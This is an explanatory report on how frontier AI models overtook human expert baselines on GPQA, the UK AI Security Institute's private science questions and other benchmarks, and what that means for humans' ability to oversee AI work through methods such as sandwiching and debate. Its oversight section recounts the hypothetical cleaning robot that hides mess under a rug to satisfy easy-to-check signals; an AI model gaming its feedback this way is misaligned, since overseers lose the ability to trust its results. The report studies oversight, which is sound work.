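# Human expert baselines and successive frontier AI models: what the record shows about human oversight

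## What is a human baseline, and what does it have to do with overseeing AI?

A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people got, under stated conditions, on a test that AI systems also take. Between 2023 and 2026, frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given date) passed expert baselines in graduate-level science, competition mathematics and some other fields. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) reviewed that record in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* and observed that the human scores stay fixed while the models improve. A crossing is the first time a model scores above a given human baseline, and in their account crossings come quickly and do not reverse. After a crossing, people still have to decide whether to trust the model's answers to questions that nobody has marked yet.

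### Benchmarks and the people who take them

The tests are benchmarks. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defined a benchmark as a combination of one or more datasets and a metric that represents some task or set of abilities and that a community of researchers uses as a shared framework for comparing methods. Later work has adapted this definition. In practice, the data are a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the metric is a scoring rule that converts counts of successes and failures into a single number.

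*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where surveyors measured elevations from a groove in a solid surface. An AI benchmark has no such reference point built in. Its scores rank models, but a score of 70% could be poor on a task most adults can do or outstanding on one that specialists fail. Comparing it with human scores on the same questions shows which is the case.

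For the comparison to be fair, people and models must take the same test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, calls for the same tasks, instructions, response format and access to outside tools. It proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting what percentage of them the system outperforms. That sample suits the framework's purpose, which is to place a system within the range of human cognitive ability, but it is a poor baseline for oversight because the people asked to approve a drug synthesis or a change to a bank's software are not a representative sample of adults. A baseline for oversight should use the scores of people who might plausibly do the supervising.

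An expert baseline is the score of people trained in the relevant field. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosopher's study of whom laypeople should believe, defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a domain and the skill to apply them to new questions. The expert score approximates how well the best available judge would do, since a regulator who wants a model's chemistry checked can hire nobody better than a good chemist. How good the approximation is depends heavily on which experts took part and how the organisers combined their results. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of research judgement, recruited 24 researchers with direct experience of their subjects and paid each to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two researchers attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Averaging the attempts would have produced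 a lower baseline, which a model would pass sooner.

A non-expert baseline comes from people who lack training in the field, even if they are skilled in another, such as a physicist answering questions on organic chemistry. These people are as used to hard problems as the experts are, so the gap between the two groups' scores reflects specialist knowledge more than general ability. They represent the many competent people who approve work outside their own subject.

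A web-assisted baseline is the score the same people get when they can use a search engine but not an AI model. It comes closest to the position of an overseer who must judge work beyond their own training, since a conscientious overseer would look things up. Looking things up does not always help much. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions on which experts with PhD-level training scored 65%, as Margondai and colleagues report. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning tested by GPQA's Diamond subset as resistant to surface-level retrieval, so a quick search is unlikely to turn up the answer. A longer search might find it, and an overseer of important work might well have a week to look.

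Some benchmark makers instead record an AI-assisted baseline, the score of people who may use an AI model. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests how well models build and improve AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps. It allowed its two participants on each task to work with the coding assistant Claude Code. It also notes that non-AI baselines of any kind are rare among benchmarks for agents. In *TasteVal*, the experts had a coding model to write their programs but had to design the experiments and interpret the results without AI.

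The term "human baseline" can mislead on its own because so many versions are in use. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares models with people on several benchmarks and takes its reference scores from each benchmark's original authors. For GPQA and for MMMU, a test with questions about images, those are expert scores. A line marked "human" on a chart of these comparisons may therefore represent a specialist on one test and somebody quite different on the next. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the organisers recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers must also report any differences between the people's test and the model's.

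### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Concern about who can check an AI system's work predates the point at which AI models crossed human baselines. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) called the problem scalable oversight and illustrated it with a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot would learn from the verdict of a user who had spent a few hours inspecting the result. Users don't have time to do this for every training example, so the robot must learn from signals that are easier to get, such as whether the user seems happy or whether dirt is visible on the floor. A robot could satisfy these signals by hiding the mess under a rug, but it would fail a detailed inspection. The user knows what a clean office looks like and lacks only the time to check.

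By 2022 the emphasis had moved to supervisors' knowledge. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. More time helps supervisors less in that situation. For example, someone who has never studied number theory can spend an afternoon on a proof and still not know whether it is correct.

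Researchers have proposed several ways round this. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. Iterated amplification combines answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for a hard question. Weak-to-strong supervision trains a strong model on labels from a weaker one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which describes these methods, notes that once a model is in use, a person usually just decides whether to accept a single model's answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists scalable oversight as a research priority but warns that techniques such as debate might not scale to superhuman systems.

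In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) find no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production. They also argue that the old problem of too little time has returned on a larger scale, because the volume of AI output may overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does. Human baselines shed little light on this problem because a person taking a benchmark answers a limited number of questions, with time allotted for each. The score is evidence of whether people know enough to check a model's work, but not of whether they could get through all of it.

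The knowledge problem is hard to study because if a model knows more than anyone, nobody can tell whether an attempt to supervise it has worked. Bowman and colleagues therefore adopted sandwiching, a method proposed in 2021 that recreates the problem on a small scale. The experimenters choose a task on which a model does better than typical people but worse than experts. These non-experts understand the task and intend to do it well, but they lack some of the necessary knowledge or skill. The model has most of the knowledge but does not apply it reliably. The non-experts may use any method to get reliable answers from the model, except that they may not get help from the experts or use anything the experts have already written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts check the result.

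Bowman and colleagues use medical advice as an example. A language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, along with much outdated and mistaken material. They ask whether people without medical training could get it to give only appropriate advice, without asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature. The group might ask a question in many different ways and accept only answers that stay the same and come with consistent, reasonable-sounding evidence. Doctors would then assess how well the group had done. If the method failed, researchers would revise it and run the exercise again. The researchers want a method that works on the first attempt, so that people can use it where no expert can check the answers.

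Sandwiching is the most direct link between benchmark scores and oversight, because it needs a model that scores between the non-expert and expert baselines. With such a model, experimenters can try out a method of supervision and learn whether it worked. Once the model outscores the experts, experimenters can no longer rely on them for that check. An answer key can partly replace the experts, and Bowman and colleagues used questions with known answers instead of live experts, but most work outside a benchmark has no answer key.

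The web-assisted baseline fits the scheme less well. People who take a web-assisted test are allowed to read the literature but not to use a model, so their scores measure how far an overseer can get by reading. A sandwiching experiment measures how far non-experts can get by working with the model when they aren't allowed to read the literature.

### The score gap and the oversight gap

Suppose one doctor tells a patient with a damaged knee that she needs surgery, and another tells her that exercise is enough. She cannot work out for herself who is right. Goldman finds this problem in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can distinguish a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

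If the patient and the surgeon both sat a medical exam, the difference between their marks would be a score gap. For AI, the score gap is a model's score minus a human baseline on the same benchmark, so it is negative before a crossing and positive after one. The patient's main problem, however, is telling good advice from bad often enough, given the harm a mistake could do her. The oversight gap is the shortfall between how well she can do this and how well she needs to.

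*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for the whole process of AI research, defining the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets. An organisation may have the people and tools to supervise and still not do so, because of expense or negligence. For a single piece of a model's work, the term has a narrower meaning, which is the shortfall between how well people can tell whether the work is right and how well they need to.

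The score gap and the oversight gap can change independently. If the surgeon went back to university for ten years, the score gap would widen, but the patient would be no worse at choosing between opinions, and she would have less need to be vigilant if the surgeon then made fewer mistakes. The oversight gap would widen if the complaint were a tumour instead of a sore knee, even with everyone's scores unchanged, because a wrong choice would do far more harm.

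The patient also doesn't need to match the doctors' knowledge to choose sensibly. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, notes that she can try to assess either the issue itself or the reliability of her advisers, and it regards the first option as extremely unpromising because training gives the experts a significant edge. Goldman lists the evidence a layperson might have about the advisers: how well each answers the other's arguments, whether further experts agree, what credentials they hold, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before. Any of this evidence can mislead. A doctor who answers quickly and smoothly may only be good at talking, and the agreement of ten doctors adds little if all ten are repeating what one teacher told them. Someone who checks a model's answer by asking a second model with much the same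 training runs a similar risk.

Researchers disagree about how far an overseer can rely on such indirect evidence. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that a reviewer can identify an error in a general-purpose AI's analysis only by already knowing the correct analysis or deriving it independently. If that holds generally, the gap between human and AI scores is a fair guide to the gap in oversight, and humans lose some ability to supervise each time a model passes a human baseline. If people can often recognise mistakes they would have made themselves, passing a baseline implies a much smaller loss of oversight. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) had already asked how people can evaluate AI systems on tasks they cannot complete themselves, and it expected that human verification of solutions would eventually be insufficient.

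A human baseline measures how well people produced answers, whereas supervising a model consists of judging answers that the model produced. A model passing the expert score on a benchmark therefore does not, on its own, show how well people can supervise it. Assessing that requires both the scores and their dates, and experiments that measured the judging directly.

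## When did models pass the experts on graduate-level science questions?

On GPQA, the standard test of graduate-level science, AI models passed the experts between September 2024 and April 2025. The date is a range because people quote four different expert scores and testers got different scores from the same model. On a private set of biology questions that the UK government uses, models passed the experts at the beginning of 2024.

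### What GPQA asks

David Rein and seven colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in November 2023. Experts wrote its 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers, and tried to make them hard to answer with a search engine. Zollicoffer and colleagues report that other experts, who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field, got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect. Non-experts who were highly skilled in other subjects got 34% right, despite having unrestricted use of the web and spending an average of over 30 minutes online. Guessing would have got 25% right.

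A blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so these scores overstate what people knew. If someone knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses at the rest, their expected score *s* is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75. By this estimate, the experts knew about 53% of the answers, and the non-experts knew 12% even after searching. Both figures are probably a little high, because people who can rule out one or two options guess better than chance.

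Some sample questions show why searching helped so little. *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the AI testing company Vals AI, reproduces several. In one, a chemist leaving the laboratory complains that her compounds are "on top of each other", and the question is what she most likely means. The answer is that the compounds have similar polarities. Chemists often separate mixtures by chromatography, in which compounds of similar polarity travel a similar distance and end up in the same place. A synthetic chemist would probably see this at once, but a physicist could search for the phrase for hours without learning that they needed to look up chromatography.

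Other questions require a calculation. One gives the lifetimes of two quantum states, a billionth and a hundred-millionth of a second, and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell them apart. A short-lived state has an uncertain energy, and the uncertainty is roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by the lifetime. For the shorter-lived state, that is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts. Only one of the options, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger than that.

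Most published scores come from a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. A question got into Diamond if both of the experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not (no more than one in three, according to Vals AI). These conditions remove many questions with ambiguous or disputed answers. They also limit the non-experts' average on Diamond to at most one third.

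GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when GPQA came out, scored 39%, already above the web-assisted baseline of 34%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs GPQA Diamond itself, got only 31% from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but 42% from GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in the same month as the benchmark. So there was hardly any time when a clever outsider with a search engine could expect to beat the best model on these questions. An outsider who checked the model's answers by working out their own would have been wrong more often than the model.

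### Four expert scores

Models took longer to pass the experts, and how much longer depends on which expert score is used. Two of the four scores, the 65% and the 74% that Zollicoffer and colleagues report, are based on all 448 questions.

The other two figures come from Diamond. In September 2024 OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions and compared them with its new model, o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) states that o1 was the first model to outperform these experts. Human Progress, in an extract from a *Nature* news report, puts the experts' score at just under 70%. Inside Job's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard page, gives it as 69.7%. The experts who validated the Diamond questions scored 81.2%, the highest of the four figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, uses that score as the human baseline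 on its chart. The four figures differ partly because different people answered and partly because the questions were different.

Publishers seldom explain which expert score they have used. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another testing company's results page, gives 65% as PhD experts' score on the 198 Diamond questions, although that figure comes from the full GPQA set. OpenAI used 70% when it introduced FrontierScience, a later science benchmark. The same model would appear 31, 26 or 15 points above "experts", depending on which of the three organisations' charts a reader used.

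The table below gives Diamond scores for successive models and the gap to each expert figure in percentage points. Dates are for release or announcement. Only the two Diamond columns compare people and models on the same questions. The full-set columns are included because their figures are often quoted.

| Date | Model | Diamond score | Who reported it | Gap to 69.7% (Diamond) | Gap to 81.2% (Diamond) | Gap to 65% (full set) | Gap to 74% (full set) |
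|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 31% | Epoch AI | −38.7 | −50.2 | −34.0 | −43.0 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 47% | Epoch AI | −22.7 | −34.2 | −18.0 | −27.0 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 49% | Epoch AI | −20.7 | −32.2 | −16.0 | −25.0 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 73.3% | OpenAI | +3.6 | −7.9 | +8.3 | −0.7 |
| September 2024 | o1 | 77.3% | OpenAI | +7.6 | −3.9 | +12.3 | +3.3 |
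| December 2024 | o3 | 87.7% | Stanford HAI | +18.0 | +6.5 | +22.7 | +13.7 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | Epoch AI | +14.3 | +2.8 | +19.0 | +10.0 |
| End of 2025 | Best model of the year | 93.0% | Stanford HAI | +23.3 | +11.8 | +28.0 | +19.0 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.5% | Vals AI | +25.8 | +14.3 | +30.5 | +21.5 |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis | +26.6 | +15.1 | +31.3 | +22.3 |

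### How the crossing date moves

The scores in that table come from several testers, and the date when models passed some of the expert figures depends on the tester, as the next table shows. Announced scores are dated to the announcement. The others are dated to the model's release, because Epoch AI and Vals AI could test only models they had access to.

| Expert score to pass | Announced scores | Epoch AI's own runs | Vals AI's own runs |
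|---|---|---|---|
| 69.7% (Diamond) | September 2024, o1-preview | December 2024, o1 | December 2024, o1 |
| 81.2% (Diamond) | December 2024, o3 | March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro | April 2025, o3 |
| 65% (full set) | September 2024, o1-preview | December 2024, o1 | December 2024, o1 |
| 74% (full set) | September 2024, o1 | December 2024, o1 | January 2025, o3-mini |

The earliest and latest dates are only seven months apart, even though the expert figures span 16 points, because the models improved in a jump. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering, and it scored almost 27 points more than GPT-4o in OpenAI's own comparison. A single generation of models therefore passed three of the four expert figures. If progress had been slow and even, the choice of expert figure might have changed the date by years.

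Something similar happened on MMMU, a test with questions about images. OpenAI described o1, which scored 78.2%, as the first model to be competitive with human experts on the test. Stanford HAI compares models with the best human expert, who scored 88.6%, and in February 2026 the leading model was still 0.4 points short. Both descriptions, made 17 months apart, are accurate.

The GPQA score of o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024, is the hardest in the record to trust. OpenAI reported 73.3%, but Epoch AI got 50%. The 23-point gap is too large to be chance, because the standard error of a score near 70% on 198 questions is only about 3 points. The scoring method might explain some of the gap. Vals AI, following GPQA's creators, uses a program that searches each response for a phrase such as "answer is (C)", so a correct answer in another form gets no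 credit. A few weaker models scored between 13% and 15% in Epoch AI's runs, far below the score expected from guessing, which suggests that they often failed to produce an answer the program could read. Perhaps o1-preview had the same problem.

The evidence is stronger for the full version of o1. OpenAI reported a score of 77.3% in September, and when the model came out in December, Epoch AI got 76% and 77% in two configurations. Vals AI got 73.2%. All of these are above the 69.7% scored by OpenAI's PhDs. December 2024 is therefore the safest date for when a model first outscored them, since outsiders could by then repeat the result on a model that anyone could use.

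April 2025 is the safest date for when models passed the stricter figure of 81.2%. Vals AI measured Gemini 2.5 Pro at 80.8%, less than one question short. OpenAI released o3 in April, and both testers scored it above 81.2%, at 82% and 84.1%, though below the 87.7% from December. Developers can give a model more computing time per question than outside testers do. For example, OpenAI ran o1 at its highest setting.

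In a separate analysis of eight models, each from a different developer, Epoch AI checked whether developers exaggerate their scores. It subtracted its own score from the developer's and divided the difference by the standard error of its own score. For GPT-5, the developer reported 85.7% and Epoch AI found 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points, which gives 0.55. A result would have to reach about 2 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the largest of the eight was 1. Six of the eight developers reported slightly higher scores than Epoch AI found. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, the test could easily miss an exaggeration of 4 points, which is more than the 3.6 points by which o1-preview beat OpenAI's PhDs. But it would detect an exaggeration large enough to mean that the models of 2025 and 2026 had not really passed the experts.

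Sandwiching needs a model that scores between the non-experts and the experts. On GPQA, models entered that range in November 2023 and left it between September 2024 and April 2025. Researchers therefore had at most about 17 months to use GPQA for sandwiching while people with the right PhD could still be expected to know better than the best available model.

### From crossing to saturation

By the end of 2025 the best score was about 93%, and gains after that were small. *GPQA Diamond*, a directory page on There's AI For That, lists developer-reported scores of 93.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and 94.4% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March.

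Each Diamond question is worth about half a percentage point. Vals AI's 95.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview means the model got 189 questions right and nine wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol, second in the same ranking, was on average half a question behind. A difference that small does not show which model is better at science, particularly if a few answers in the key are wrong.

Testers stopped relying on GPQA during 2026. In May, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called it "clearly saturated" and argued that its recipe no longer worked for benchmarks that combine plain-text questions, easily marked answers, and tasks an expert can finish in a few hours. Vals AI has archived the test and no longer runs it on new models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from the index it uses to rank models overall, but it still publishes the scores separately.

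Measured against the 81.2% expert figure, the score gap can't exceed 18.8 points, and GPT-6 Astra's lead is already 15.1. The gap grew by 5.3 points between the o3 announcement and the end of 2025, then by 3.3 points in 2026. This slowdown reflects how few questions models still got wrong, so it doesn't show that they were improving more slowly relative to scientists.

### o1 in physics, chemistry and biology

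o1 passed OpenAI's PhDs with an average score of 77.3%, but its results varied widely across the three subjects. OpenAI published the following scores.

| Model | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | All of Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.5% | 40.2% | 61.6% | 50.6% |
| o1-preview | 89.4% | 59.9% | 65.9% | 73.3% |
| o1 | 92.8% | 64.7% | 69.2% | 77.3% |

Physics and chemistry count for much more of the overall score than biology. OpenAI also had each model answer every question 64 times and graded only its most common answer. Each of these scores must correspond to a whole number of correct answers, and OpenAI's scores fit a Diamond set of 86 physics, 93 chemistry and 19 biology questions. With those weights, physics accounts for about 14.5 points of the rise from GPT-4o to o1, chemistry for about 11.5 and biology for less than one.

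OpenAI's o1 outscored the PhDs overall because of its physics results. It got one in 14 physics questions wrong, compared with more than a third of the chemistry questions. If it had done no better in physics than in chemistry, its overall score would have been about 65%, below that of the PhDs. A chemist who read that o1 had surpassed people with PhDs, and checked its answers less carefully as a result, would have missed many errors.

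OpenAI's announcement does not show whether o1 was better or worse than chemists at chemistry, because it contains no scores by subject for the people. Their 69.7% is an average across subjects, and if the chemistry questions were harder for everyone, the chemists may have scored less than o1's 64.7% on them. There is much less doubt in physics, since physicists would have needed about 93% to match o1. The biology result is close to useless on its own, because 19 questions give a standard error of more than 10 points. When each model's most common answer was scored, o1-preview got 73.7% in biology and o1 got 68.4%, a difference of one question.

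It is uncertain why models passed the experts in physics first. Many physics questions, like the one about the lifetimes of quantum states, can be solved by calculating step by step from a known principle, and o1 was trained for that kind of work. The question about the chemist's compounds depends instead on knowing how people talk in a laboratory. GPT-4o, which did not have o1's training, was slightly better at biology than at physics.

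OpenAI cautioned that its findings "do not imply that o1 is more capable than a PhD in all respects". It claimed only that the model was better at some problems that someone with a PhD would be expected to solve. Andrew White, a chemist at the non-profit FutureHouse, told *Nature* that chatbots had barely improved at supporting scientific tasks since GPT-4, but that the o1 series had changed this (reproduced by Human Progress).

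By 2026 the weakness in chemistry had largely disappeared. Even if all nine errors that Vals AI recorded for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were in chemistry, the model would still have scored 90% in that subject. This does not rule out a weakness in biology, where nine errors would be almost half the questions.

### The UK AI Security Institute's private questions

Much better evidence on biology comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that began in 2023 and has tested more than 30 frontier models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The institute developed two private question sets, one in biology and one in chemistry. Each has over 280 questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge of the field. The person or model has to write an answer instead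 of choosing one.

For its expert baseline, AISI tested people with PhDs in relevant subjects and some professionals it considered equivalent, such as people with four or more years in biosecurity policy. They scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. These scores are lower than the 65% that experts scored on GPQA, partly because AISI's test was open-ended and GPQA is multiple choice, where guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right. The broad range of topics probably lowers the scores too, since few biologists know experiment design, bioinformatics tools and bench technique equally well.

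A model first outscored the biologists at the beginning of 2024. AISI reports model scores relative to the expert baseline, which was 38%. In 2022 models scored about 40% below that baseline, or roughly 23%, and by 2025 the best model scored about 60% above it, or roughly 61%. The 2025 model was far ahead of people with PhDs but still lost nearly 40% of the marks, so its answers were not safe to accept unchecked, even though the people best placed to check them had scored only 38%.

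AISI gives no date for when models passed experts in chemistry. Its summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, describes chemistry as fast catching up, while the full report's milestones include models outperforming PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in both biology and chemistry. Models passed experts first in biology on these questions and first in physics on GPQA, so "graduate-level science" has no single crossing date, even within a single year.

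Models passed the experts in biology some months before any did so on GPQA. At that time Claude 3 Opus, one of the strongest models available, scored only 47% on Diamond in Epoch AI's run. The lower expert baseline in biology explains part of the difference. The biology date is also approximate. AISI plots each model at its original release date but sometimes tested a later version, particularly for models from before 2025, so some scores may appear on the chart months too early. Outsiders cannot check this because AISI does not name the models. The date could also be too late, because AISI often did not give models the computing time or custom software that might have raised their scores.

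### Why keep a test private?

GPQA's questions have been public since 2023, and sites such as Vals AI print examples with worked solutions. Some of the questions may have been in a model's training data, in which case its score partly measures memory. Stanford HAI says this problem, known as contamination, can falsely inflate scores. It mentions criticism in 2025 that Meta might have trained Llama 4 on benchmark test data, a claim Meta disputed. A developer can also tune a model towards a well-known test without training on the answers.

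Questions that have never been published remove most of this risk, and several organisations now rely on them. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis doubled the share of its index that depends on private material to 40% to make the index harder to game. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI describe Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of academic questions. They hold back part of the set to check whether models have overfitted to the rest.

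AISI's results make it hard to argue that models passed the experts on GPQA mainly by memorising leaked questions. If they had, they should have lagged behind experts on questions they could not have seen, but in biology they passed the experts sooner than on GPQA. Leaks could still have added a few points to some GPQA scores.

Because AISI keeps its questions secret, nobody outside it can repeat its tests or check its marking for mistakes, so others have to take the results on trust. Epoch AI could discover that its score for o1-preview differed from OpenAI's by 23 points only because both had the questions. Open-ended answers are also hard to mark because they can be partly right. AISI uses a group of language models to judge answers to its troubleshooting questions, and it says that checking the quality of automatic marking remains a significant part of its work.

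### Advice in the laboratory

Some of AISI's written questions are about troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment went wrong, which is closer to a scientific supervisor's work than the others are. Experts scored 44% on these questions in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first outperformed them in mid-2024, and by the time of the report every frontier model AISI tested did. The best model's score was almost 90% higher than the experts', which would be about 83% on the 44% baseline.

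Beginners in the lab often cannot describe what has gone wrong, so AISI also wrote questions that pair an image with the sort of message a novice might send. The questions cover problems a novice would meet while following a written procedure, such as identifying the colonies in a petri dish, dealing with contamination or reading an instrument correctly. AISI ran each model 20 times on each of three tasks, which it has not identified. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on these tasks.

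For a long time, the models' answers to these questions were far worse than those of a PhD student in a relevant laboratory. Models first outperformed the experts in mid-2025, a year later than on the written questions. During that year, the best model gave better advice than an experienced scientist from a written description, but a scientist who could look at the dish still had an advantage. An overseer's advantage can therefore depend on the model's perception as well as its knowledge.

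AISI also asked models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and checked them without an answer key or a comparison with experts. A model scored each protocol out of ten, and a score below five meant that at least one essential component was missing. AISI then had some of the protocols tested in a laboratory to see whether the scores could be trusted. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI has since studied how well non-experts do with such help.

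Success at these tasks did not extend to everything a biologist does with the same knowledge. AISI gave models web search and bioinformatics software and asked them to design plasmids, small circular pieces of DNA that genetic engineers use. The models could find the right sequences in online databases even when the instructions did not name them, but they struggled to complete a whole design, sometimes putting the sequences together in the wrong order.

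## How far can the human scores themselves be trusted?

The human scores are much rougher than the model scores they are compared with. Two groups of people with PhDs scored more than 11 points apart on the same 198 GPQA Diamond questions. The expert score for MMLU, a long-standing test of general knowledge, is an estimate, and no measurement supports the one quoted for Humanity's Last Exam. Errors like these can shift the date when a model first passed the human score by months, but they are too small to overturn the later GPQA results, in which models scored above the experts.

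### Why the validators did so well on Diamond

The experts' 81.2% score on Diamond comes from answers that were also used to select its questions. Two experts, called validators, checked each question, and Diamond kept those that both validators got right and most non-experts got wrong. According to a post by one of GPQA's creators on an NYU website, a question also qualified if one validator was right and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake.

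As a simplified example, suppose an expert has a 0.9 chance of answering each question in the easier half of the collection and a 0.4 chance in the harder half, for an average of 65%. Suppose also that only questions two such experts both answer correctly are kept. An easy question is kept with probability 0.9² = 0.81 and a hard one with probability 0.4² = 0.16, so easy questions make up 84% of the final set. The two validators score 100% on this set because every question either of them missed was removed. A new expert would score about 82%. Of the 35-point rise from 65% to 100%, 17 points reflect easier questions and 18 reflect luck that a new expert would not share.

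The condition on non-experts biases their score the other way. Suppose they have a 0.45 chance of answering each easy question correctly and can only guess on the hard ones, for an average of 35%. If at least two of three non-experts must also answer a question wrong for it to be included, the results are as follows.

| Group | All questions | Kept questions, original answers | Kept questions, new people |
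|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 65% | 100% | 79% |
| Non-experts | 35% | 22% | 41% |

The two groups were 78 points apart in the original answers, but new people from the same groups would be only 38 points apart. A researcher who used the original answers to plan a sandwiching experiment would overestimate the experts' advantage.

The real validators scored less than 100% because the creators allowed for demonstrable mistakes. If at least one of the two was right on every Diamond question, a score of 81.2% means the other was wrong on about 38% of them, or roughly 75 questions. The score therefore depends on how generously the creators excused mistakes as well as on how much the experts knew.

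OpenAI's recruits, who had no part in choosing the questions, scored 69.7%. That is 138 out of 198, which is consistent with one answer per question, and the standard error is about 3.3 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference from 81.2%.

Their score is also lower than the 79% to 82% in the example, perhaps because real questions vary less in difficulty. If experts had a 78% chance of answering a question correctly in one half and a 52% chance in the other, the average would still be 65%, but a new expert would score only 70% on the questions that two validators both answered correctly. The recruits may also have been less well matched to the questions, or less motivated. OpenAI describes them only as experts with PhDs and does not give their number, fields, pay or time limits.

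The recruits' score is the better of the two guides for oversight because the recruits, like a chemist hired to check a model's work, had not helped remove the problems that chemists get wrong.

### Figures attached to the wrong questions

Zollicoffer and colleagues, like many others, report the remaining two expert figures, 65% and 74%, as scores on the 448-question benchmark. According to the NYU post, both come from the extended set, which contains every question the team collected before any filtering.

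The 74% is an estimate of how often experts agree, on reflection, that a question has the answer its writer intended, not a score that anyone got. Validators agreed with the question writer 65% of the time. The creators then read the disagreements and found that in a quarter of them, the validator had admitted or described a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement gives 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35, or about 74%.

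Published pages mix these figures up. Inspect Evals' *GPQA* documents the Diamond test in a library of ready-made evaluations, which Epoch AI adapted for its own runs. The page first gives experts' accuracy as 65%, but under a table of Diamond results it gives the human expert baseline "from the paper" as 69.7%. The second figure came from people OpenAI recruited, ten months after the paper.

The choice of baseline affects how to read the three December 2025 results in that table. GPT-5.1 scored 65.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9%. All three beat a 65% baseline, two beat 69.7%, and only Gemini 3 Pro beats 81.2%.

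### How evaluators make a human baseline

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines. They used research on measurement theory and AI evaluation to draw up a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting baselines. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure differences between people and models.

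An earlier critique, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023), examined SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two sets of language tests on which AI systems had already overtaken people. The human baseline had fallen to eighth place on the SuperGLUE leaderboard.

People and systems often answered different sets of questions. On BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test set, while the systems answered the full set. The people scored 89.0% and the best system 92.4%. With 100 questions, the standard error of the human score is about 3 points, so the system's 3.4-point lead was only slightly more than one standard error.

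Some of the people had little reason to try hard. Workers on one reading task earned an average of $3.60 an hour, and the organisers of the first version of SQuAD advised workers to complete five questions in two minutes. Pay for GPQA was far better, at almost $100 an hour on average, but its experts also had limited time. The NYU post's rough breakdown of costs allows 15 minutes for each expert check, whereas the non-experts, who could earn large bonuses, spent over 35 minutes per question.

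Organisers also turned answers into scores in different ways. For most SuperGLUE tasks, the human score came from a majority vote, usually of five people, but for a task on word meanings it was the average of individual scores, 80%. If five people are each right 80% of the time on a two-way choice, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. Real mistakes overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but the scoring method alone could still change the result by several points. Tedeschi and colleagues add that benchmark papers often omitted how many people took part and what their backgrounds were.

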